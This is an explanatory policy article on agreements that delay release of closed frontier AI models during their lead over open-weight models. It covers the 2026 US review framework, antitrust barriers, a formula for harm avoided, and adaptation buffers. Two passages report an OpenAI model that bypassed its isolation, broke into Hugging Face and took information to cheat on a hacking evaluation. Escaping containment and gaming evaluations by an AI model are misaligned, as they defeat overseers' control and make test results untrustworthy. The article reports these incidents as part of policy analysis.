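# Agreements on releasing AI models that cover only the closed frontier's lead over open-weight models

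## What an agreement limited to closed models covers

Under a lead-only agreement, AI companies that keep their models on their own servers delay or restrict the release of a dangerous model, while developers who publish their models for anyone to download are not bound. The closed-model companies have usually been ahead, and the agreement works only while that lead lasts. Once somebody publishes a downloadable model with the same abilities, holding back the closed model keeps those abilities from almost nobody.

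In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces a series of government interventions to that announcement: export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a restricted launch at OpenAI two weeks later, and in August a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. Officials left open models out of the framework, according to people briefed on it. So the United States now has something close to an arrangement that covers only the closed models' lead over open ones. What it can achieve depends first on how closed and open models differ.

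### What publishing the weights gives up

Training a language model produces a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are stored in one or more files. Anyone with these files and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the files and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. News reports often call such models "open" or "open-source", though strictly an open-source model would also come with its training code and data.

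Keeping the model file private lets a developer monitor and restrict how the model is used. Every request to a closed model passes through machines the developer runs or rents, so the developer can log it, scan it with a classifier (a program that flags, for example, requests for malware) and notice when one customer sends thousands of suspicious requests. The developer can ban that customer, or require proof of identity before giving access to riskier functions. It can also fix a fault for every user at once by swapping in a corrected version, or switch the model off. Something like this last step happened on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the public lost access to both. The government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models came back (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release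 AI model evaluation framework*).

None of this carries over to a downloaded copy. The developer can't see the requests or ban the person making them. Classifiers usually run alongside a model, so a user can leave them out. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is in the weights, but anyone able to train the model further can remove it. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a better version, the old copies still work. Deleting the original download does little once other people have copied the file, so a company can't undo a mistaken open release, though it can reverse a closed one in an afternoon.

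Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that most thinking about AI safety assumes a small number of companies running proprietary models on platforms where somebody can intervene. His example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which had promised to publish the weights. He expects such releases to bring substantial benefits, including a boom in new businesses, as well as harms that nobody can yet name. Clark is not a neutral party, because his company sells closed models, but the technical point does not depend on his opinion.

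Hosting companies can still control some use of open-weight models, though. Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer, since its weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. Many users of a model that size will rent it from a hosting company, which can keep logs and ban people. A government or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers needs no host. The controls around closed models can also fail. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the OpenAI model behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Keeping the weights private doesn't make a model safe, but it gives the developer more chances to fix what went wrong.

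### The lead, and ways of using it

The closed frontier is the set of most capable closed models at a given date. Any claim about it has to specify whether unreleased models count, because laboratories use models internally before selling them, and counting those models puts the frontier further ahead. The lead is the time between a closed model reaching some ability and an open-weight model matching it. According to Clark, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lead in hacking skills at four to seven months in 2026.

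A capability gap, unlike a time lag, is the difference in score, or in tasks completed, between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. People use the two measures interchangeably, but they can move in opposite directions. If the whole field speeds up, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in ability. Followers can also catch up by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, so keeping a model from the public may slow them a little too.

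A hold is the period during which a developer keeps a finished model from general release. The strictest kind of lead-only agreement is a full hold, in which nobody outside the company uses the model until the period ends. The company can use the time to test the model and build better classifiers. Outsiders can only act on a warning that a model can break into some kind of system, without the model to help them find the security holes.

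Early access for trusted defenders deals with that problem. The developer still keeps the model from the public but gives it to selected organisations, such as the operators of banks, hospitals or power grids, so that they can find and fix their own weak points before attackers have an equivalent tool. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview took this form. The preparation window is the part of the lead in which defenders can act. It will generally be shorter than the full lead, since defenders can't start until somebody gives them the model or at least tells them what it can do.

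A government review before release requires less of a developer than either of these. Officials get the model for a fixed time and test it, and the developer may or may not change anything as a result. A review reliably produces information, and any delay is a side effect. A company that hands over a finished model thirty days before a launch date it had already chosen will still launch on that date, so a thirty-day review is not necessarily a thirty-day pause, though some people describe it as one.

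Each of these arrangements addresses marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline. For an agreement that covers only the closed frontier's lead, the natural baseline is the best open-weight model already available, because the agreement cannot reduce the risks from models that anyone can already download.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) made an earlier proposal for developers to stop together. Whenever a frontier model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other frontier developers would pause work on similar models until they had analysed the danger and taken precautions. The paper set out four versions, ranging from one that relied only on public pressure to one that made pausing a legal duty. It also proposed that participants keep frontier weights unpublished, because nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are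 public. The scheme therefore restricted participants more than an agreement covering only the closed models' lead would, but it did little to constrain developers who didn't join.

### The US framework

The clearest working example is in the United States. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

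Trump had been due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* adds that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The signed order gives the government 30 days with each model. Earlier drafts reportedly gave it 90, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

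In Section 3 of the White House text, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" together, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

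The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts tend to describe them as coming before public release. Trump's order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so a developer who went through every step might keep a model from the public for well over a month. A developer could also skip the whole process.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a classified threshold. A model that was dangerous because of its biology capabilities but had only ordinary hacking skills would apparently not be covered. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the government will share results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for answering, and that a developer that disagrees with a designation has little basis for disputing it.

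The framework is unpublished, and most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings in early August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, officials defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They excluded open models and said nothing in the framework should restrict an open model once its developer has released it. The same sources found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk.

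During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whose employees. Limits on officials would be an ordinary precaution against leaks, but limits on the developer's own staff would also slow the company's internal use of its best model, which would be a real disadvantage of taking part.

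Trump's order covers AI models in general, and officials seem to have added the exclusion of open models while drafting the framework. Even without the exclusion, the phrase "state-of-the-art" would have had much of the same effect. Suppose officials review a closed model in January because of what it can do to computer networks, and an open-weight model matches it in June. By then better closed models exist, so the open model is not state of the art and falls outside the definition, even though it has the abilities that justified the January review. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would cover both models.

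The framework provides a review window but no promise to withhold anything. Under Trump's order, the section cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance, and the order does not require delaying a model that worries the reviewers.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of what the administration does, thinks it is false to call the arrangement "voluntary." The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. Two weeks after that, OpenAI announced that it was starting GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On the Center's reading, OpenAI agreed to the request because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

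Both episodes are good evidence that the government can get a delay when it wants one. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because they happened before it was finished and the export controls rest on separate powers. WSGR Data Advisor does connect the two, saying that a model officials designate for its cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for export controls. A developer who volunteers for review may therefore be giving the government grounds for a restriction. It is hard to guess whether that makes companies more or less cooperative.

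### What has happened since August 2026

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials then briefed a wider group on 4 August, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. They discussed open-source models at these meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. They had not made clear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could be included.

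Companies left out of the discussions complained, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics worried the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start. By September, a coalition from left and right wanted the framework's text published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

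There is no public list of the models that have gone through the finished framework, and the known cases all come from the weeks before it was finished. Forlini counts GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the last two of which the government took off the market and later allowed back, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said on 21 July it had shared with the government ahead of release. Outsiders can time the hold only for GPT-5.6, which began a limited preview on 26 June and launched broadly on 9 July, thirteen days later.

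More information may not come soon, because in June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal*.

The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories endorsed four layers of control: monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor,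 and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The reported terms concern how companies supervise their models and don't require them to delay releases, so the accord is not a lead-only agreement, though one could begin at its regular meetings.

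On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force is meant to carry out the accord, and Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). By mid-October it had told laboratories to report incidents and had begun working to a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which falls in February 2027 if counted from then.

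### Hassabis's proposal and the antitrust problem

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has proposed something close to a self-regulatory organisation. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under federal supervision. According to Clark's summary, a standards body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that concern national security. Frontier laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, "formalisation could quickly follow".

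Hassabis's plan, like the executive order, calls for a voluntary thirty-day review before release, and Clark takes the overlap as a sign that the industry is settling on a common position. The main differences are that Hassabis would put the expertise in a standing body with published aims instead of a classified process, and that he openly expects the review to become compulsory. He would also use the tests to help define a frontier model, so the difficulty with a moving frontier could come back, depending on whether the standards body measured models against a fixed level of ability or against each other.

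Both schemes run through an outside body, and there is a legal reason to prefer that. Under competition law, agreements between rivals to restrict output are suspect, and an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep their next models off the market for three months looks, on its face, like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists output restrictions among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation between laboratories, along with price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. The kinds of cooperation he wants to make possible include a joint pause in development.

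Felstead argues that the possibility of a court case may be enough to deter companies from such a pause, even if the fear is not well founded. He doesn't claim that a court would strike the pause down. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to issue guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead would go further and surveys legislative safe harbours modelled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research. Alaga and Schuett had suggested a simpler way to avoid some of the difficulty, in which a shared auditor tests every developer's models and notifies the others when one fails, so that rivals need not deal with each other directly.

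Until the doubt is resolved, companies can probably meet to discuss safety standards, as the accord's signatories have agreed to do, at fairly low risk, but they cannot safely agree on a launch date. A developer that gives the government a model to test makes no agreement with a competitor, which may be part of why the working example took the form of a review and why no full hold between companies exists.

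Congress could resolve the antitrust question with a statute, which would let the closed developers make a firmer promise to one another but would not constrain Moonshot or anyone else who publishes weights. The closed companies could lawfully hold back a dangerous model together for as long as they liked, but a model with the same abilities might be free to download a few months later. The remaining question is whether restraint achieves anything if it ends when an open model catches up.

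## How to calculate what holding back is worth

If an open-weight model will match a closed one in four months, keeping the closed model from the public prevents at most four months of any extra harm it would have caused. A short formula can be used to estimate the harm prevented, although people disagree about most of the numbers that go into it. The extra harm is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the closed model is compared with.

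### Extra harm compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a way to assess marginal risk when the debate was mostly about whether to publish weights at all. Marginal risk here is how much an open model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. An open model that repeats facts about viruses from Wikipedia adds very little, however alarming the facts are.

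Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

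In their own trial analyses, the marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. The hacking result is now out of date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The method is still useful, but a lead-only agreement reverses the question, which becomes how much harm a closed model would add in a world that already has open ones.

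The value of holding back a model depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several in use, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. To see how far the results can differ, suppose criminals attempt 50 serious attacks a month, and each success does 10 units of harm. They succeed 1% of the time without AI, 2% of the time with the best open-weight model, and 4% of the time once a new closed model is on general release.

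With the closed model available, the attacks do 20 units of harm a month. That is 15 more than they would do without AI and 10 more than they would do with only the best open model. Suppose somebody then publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. The attacks still do 20 units of harm a month, 15 of them because of AI, but the closed model's marginal risk over the best open model falls to zero.

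*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses "pre-AI" for a baseline without modern AI systems and "post-AI" for one that includes the riskiest models already available. A lead-only agreement needs the post-AI baseline. Whether companies should also use it to set their own safeguards is a separate and more contentious question.

Estimating marginal risk for a real model takes more than three success rates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as building scenarios that trace each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating each path's likelihood and severity. The estimate also depends on who uses the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's money, skills and equipment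 to a partly built ladder to which AI adds rungs. A state intelligence service may gain little from a model because its ladder is nearly complete, and a novice may gain little because too many rungs are still missing. Most of the extra harm would come from people for whom the model supplies the last few missing rungs.

An estimate of biological risk based only on written protocols would probably be too high. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people could complete the multi-stage work. Hacking tests are more realistic because the whole attack happens on computers, although AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

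### The basic sum

The formula below is an illustration constructed for this purpose, and the numbers in it are invented.

**Harm avoided during the lead = s × m × min(D, L)**

- **L** is the lead in months, counted from the day the closed model would otherwise have gone on general release.
- **D** is the length of the hold in months.
- **m** is the extra expected harm per month from general access to the closed model, with the best open-weight model as the baseline.
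- **s** is the share of that harm that the agreement prevents.

The expression min(D, L) means the smaller of D and L. Suppose the lead is four months, the hold lasts six months, the extra harm is 10 units a month, and the agreement prevents 80% of it. The harm avoided is 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 32 units. Multiplying by the full six months would give 48, which is too high because anyone can download an equivalent model during the last two months, so holding back prevents no extra harm then.

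Four months is a realistic lead, though perhaps slightly generous. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December. The six-month hold is much longer than the US government's review window. With the same values for m and s, a thirty-day review would avoid 8 units of harm if it actually delayed a launch by a month. OpenAI's thirteen-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 would have avoided between 3 and 4 units.

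The share s is below 100% because restricted models leak. Somebody may steal the weights, or an employee of a trusted partner may misuse their access. A closed developer that stays out of the agreement does more damage than a leak, because the benefit of holding back ends when anyone puts an equally capable model on general release. If an outside developer does so after one month, the harm avoided drops from 32 to 8, even though open models are still three months away. The drop would be smaller if that developer had good safeguards.

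Safeguards also affect m. General access to a closed model usually includes monitoring, classifiers and bans. If these would have stopped half the misuse, m is 5 instead of 10, and the six-month hold is worth 16. A hold is therefore worth most for a dangerous model whose developer cannot yet guard it well. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, and advise analysts to check how well the safeguards work.

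If open models need only two months to catch up, the value of a hold falls from the original 32 to 16, and extending the hold makes no difference. If m also doubles to 20, the value returns to 32. The lead can therefore shrink while the stakes rise, leaving the value of a hold hardly changed.

The calculation so far assumes that m stays constant until an open model catches up, which is unlikely. Open models improve in steps, and each step may let attackers do a bit more of what the closed model would have allowed. If the extra risk falls steadily from 10 to zero over the four-month lead, it averages 5 a month, and the benefit of holding back for the whole lead falls from 32 units to 16. Because the extra risk is highest at the start, a two-month hold avoids 12 of those 16 units, or three-quarters, compared with half if m is constant.

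The calculation also simplifies by treating the benefit of holding back as ending abruptly when the lead does. Williams and colleagues examine a closely related claim, that a company can relax its safeguards without raising total risk once a rival has released an equally capable and less guarded model. They find that, for misuse, this is true only if bad actors know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, and they point out that switching from a closed model to an open one can be fairly costly.

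If those conditions fail, releasing the closed model still does some harm after an open model has caught up. Suppose that harm is 2 units a month. The last two months of the six-month hold then avoid 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 3.2 units, which raises the total only slightly, from 32 to 35.2. The correction would be large for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because accidents grow with the number of people using risky models. A popular closed model that gives such advice adds harm even if an open model already gives it.

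### Harm after the lead ends

A hold that only keeps a model away from people mostly postpones harm. Suppose the new abilities cause 10 units of harm a month once they are generally available, and count the harm over the four-month lead and the 24 months after the open release. Without a hold, the total is 280 units. The hold avoids 32 of them, or about 11%, and after that the harm continues as it would have without the hold.

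The lead can be worth more if people use it to build lasting defences. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this the centre of her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Many of the defences she suggests, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack, do not involve AI and keep working after somebody publishes the weights.

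To include them, the sum needs one more term:

**Harm avoided afterwards = r × h × T**

Here h is the monthly harm after the open release, T is the number of months counted, and r is the fraction by which the new defences reduce that harm. If the harm is 10 a month for 24 months and the defences cut it by 10%, the term comes to 24. Adding the 32 from the lead itself gives 56, a fifth of the original 280. With a 15% cut, the term would be 36, which is more than the 32 from the lead, so a modest but lasting improvement in defences can be worth more than the whole period of restricted access.

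A defence belongs in r only if people would not have built it without the agreement. This condition is hard to meet, because banks and hospitals would also get the closed model on an ordinary launch day and could start looking for their own weak points then. Early access gives them time with the model before attackers have it. Under a full hold they get only a warning, and r may be close to zero if they do little in response.

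Both terms also depend on the length of the lead. If halving the lead to two months also halves what defenders get done, the total falls from 56 to 28. The loss would be smaller if defenders make the most valuable repairs first, and larger if the important ones take longer than two months.

### Why four months is not always the same distance

People usually quote the lead in months, but what an attacker gains from the closed model depends on the capability gap, which can grow while the lead stays the same.

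A closed model's lead in months can be converted fairly simply into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. If that length doubles every *d* months, a closed model with a lead of *L* months can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as open-weight models can. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the slower rate, a four-month lead means tasks about 1.4 times as long, and at the faster rate about 1.8 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

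Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a similar figure for general tasks. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months and the closed models' doubling time at 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3.

General test scores show the same effect less neatly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. Four months of progress therefore used to add 2 points and now adds nearly 5. But when Epoch AI directly measured open-weight models' lag behind the frontier, it found an average of four months and 8 points for models released since January 2026, compared with three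 months and about 7 points in an earlier estimate. These point gaps are larger than the trend would suggest, perhaps because closed models arrive in jumps, so months can be converted into points only approximately.

There is good evidence that AI capabilities have accelerated, though it comes mostly from a narrow range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures, with the trend for reasoning models roughly two to three times as steep. Those three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train for the tasks. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models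 in predicting the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. It is hard to judge how far that carries over to hacking or to open developers' models.

This means that L and m do not vary independently in the calculation. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that m is proportional to the capability gap. If progress stays at the same speed and the lead shrinks from four months to two, the gap also halves, so m falls to 5. The harm avoided during the lead then falls from 32 to 8, because both L and m have halved. If the lead stays at four months and progress doubles in speed, m rises to 20 and the harm avoided rises to 64.

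The case in which L halves and m doubles is therefore less typical than it looks. If m is proportional to the gap, progress would have to be four times as fast. The same case could arise without that speed-up if new models cross a threshold, such as going from helping with parts of an attack to completing one unaided. Harm probably does rise in steps like that, which is a reason to estimate m for each kind of attack rather than take it from an index.

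### One hold, or a hold on every model

The discussion so far concerns a single model. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, from policies aimed at the moving frontier. Holding back one model suits a policy aimed at a fixed capability. The company holds back the first model that has the capability while defenders prepare. Eventually an open model has it too, and the company can release its next closed model on time. The company loses its commercial advantage once, for a few months.

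If every new closed model is dangerous in some new way, the company has to hold them all back. Suppose closed developers finish a new generation every four months, open developers match each one four months later, and m and s are still 10 and 0.8. The table shows the results once this pattern is steady.

| Hold on each model | Months in every four when the best closed model on general release beats the best open one | Harm avoided per year |
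|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| 1 month | 3 | 24 |
| 2 months | 2 | 48 |
| 3 months | 1 | 72 |
| 4 months | 0 | 96 |
| 6 months | 0 (open models are ahead for 2) | 96 |

Until the hold is as long as the lead, each extra month avoids another 24 units of harm a year and uses up another quarter of the companies' advantage. At that point the best closed model on general release is no better than the best open one, and customers have much less reason to pay for it. A longer hold prevents no additional harm and leaves the companies offering the public something worse than the free alternative, so users who want the best model will move to an open one. Only the last two months of a single six-month hold are wasted, but six-month holds on every model would be hard for any business to survive.

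Repeated holds also distort the measurement. AISI and others usually compare release dates, so a four-month hold on every closed model would make the lead appear to vanish. An observer might conclude that open developers had caught up and the agreement was pointless, even though the closed companies still had unreleased models four months ahead. L therefore has to run from the date the model would have come out without the hold.

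The hold might also lengthen the true lead by hindering distillation. If a six-month hold delays open developers by one month, L becomes 5 and the harm avoided on that model rises from 32 to 40.

The closed companies are now discussing something like a repeated hold, but applied to development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on measures such as how well their base models predict text. Each laboratory would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea in December and published his company's own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on prediction error. One is that prediction error does not reflect reinforcement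 learning, the later training stage in which models learn to do things like write code.

A limit on development would affect the calculation differently from a delay in release. A company can keep training its next model while it holds back a finished one, so it keeps its private lead. If it stops training, open developers gain on it. Four one-month pauses would erase a four-month lead if open developers kept their previous pace, though those who depend on closed models' outputs would probably slow down too.

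### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is the good the model would have done. A hold keeps a useful tool from researchers, small businesses and defenders who are not on the list of trusted partners. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, supports early access for defenders but acknowledges that adaptation buffers "come with a price", because delaying a model also delays its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own method cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk and does not count what is lost by not releasing the model.

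Suppose the public would have gained 3 units of benefit a month from the closed model. During the lead, the hold prevents 8 units of harm a month but gives up those 3 units, so the net gain over four months is 20 units instead of 32. If the benefits were worth 8 units a month, the net gain would be zero. Once an open model has caught up, the hold gives up less benefit for the same reason that it prevents less harm, since honest users can download the open model too. Whether a hold is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether s × m, the harm it prevents each month during the lead, is larger than the monthly benefit it gives up. If it isn't, a longer lead can't make the hold worthwhile, except through the lasting defences.

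Adding up expected harm also counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster causing 10,000 units of harm the same as a certain 10 units, though most governments would treat the two very differently. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework covers only known risks. A hold might give testers time to discover an unexpected risk, and a value of m estimated in advance would not include the benefit of that discovery.

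The sum also leaves out harm from unreleased models. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking evaluation and, according to the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A hold on general release would not have prevented this, because the company was already running the models internally.

For harm of this kind, s is zero no matter how long the hold lasts. The risk may even grow during a hold if the company keeps using the model heavily itself. Kaplan also worries mainly about what happens inside laboratories, where AI systems could improve their successors without human oversight, and limits on development at least address that. Toner says her argument about adaptation buffers applies to misuse and not to AI systems escaping human control, because people have long experience adapting to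 dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

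## The case that a few months are worth an agreement

People who think a few months are worth an agreement mostly accept that dangerous abilities will spread. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan calls it almost certain that AI with advanced hacking skills will become available worldwide. The plan treats it as an open question whether democratic countries can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defenders. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that "the defender's window is open now." OpenAI sells AI tools to defenders, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Toner, who doesn't sell AI models, made much the same argument in 2025.

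### Toner's argument

Like people who want far tighter restrictions, Toner fears that better coding and research models could help someone attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen. In her view, enough people would like to do so that some will try, and one success could kill thousands or millions. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, concluded that governments should stop such models from spreading. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards against misuse.

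Toner thinks this cannot work for long, because any given ability gets cheaper once somebody has achieved it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had already described how this happens in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their account, chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient every year, so the same spending on computing power for training buys a better model. This keeps the richest developers in front and makes them likely to meet each new danger first. But a fixed level of performance also gets cheaper, so more and more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

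Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls work because a bomb takes a lot of highly enriched uranium. If the amount needed kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

According to Toner, many supporters of open-source AI conclude from this that nobody should try to restrict anything. She replies that this "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem". If AI will soon help people take down a power grid, the failure of controls makes other defences more urgent. She proposes building those defences during the adaptation buffer. She supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer, and thinks the current practice of keeping the best models private for a while is valuable.

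She also expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders do, even if AI ends up favouring defence. In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she contrasted a disaffected teenager in a basement with the thousands of American infrastructure providers, who have to go through very old code before they can change anything. She therefore prefers to think of the danger as a transition period rather than as permanent. This is probably the best reason to care about a few months, because a head start for defenders could remove some of the worst part of a temporary danger, while postponing a permanent one would achieve little.

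Someone who finds a security flaw in software will often tell the vendor privately and wait before publishing, so that the vendor can write a fix. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that giving selected defenders a model early has the same structure. The defenders' task is harder, though, because a new model may expose thousands of flaws across other people's systems, while the vendor has one known flaw to fix.

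### What people would do with the time

Toner gives examples of useful work, though she stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could teach infrastructure operators what attackers with AI will soon be able to do and help them rework their security. They could encourage companies to build defensive software with the best available models, so that it is widely used before attackers have the same abilities. Against biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and invest in vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses at once.

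In the interview, Toner argued that for hacking, the most advanced model's abilities matter less than getting finished tools to the people who run water treatment plants and power grids, most of whom know little about AI.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more systematic account in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability, taking as given how far that ability has spread. In their framework, a developer creates the ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Withholding a model slows the spread, and adaptation deals with the steps after that.

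Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between avoidance, defence and remedy. In the case of an attack on a power grid, avoidance measures discourage people from attempting one, through better detection and international agreements on prosecution. Defence measures make an attempt fail, such as AI tools that find and patch security holes. Remedy measures limit the damage from an attempt that succeeds, such as backup power in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

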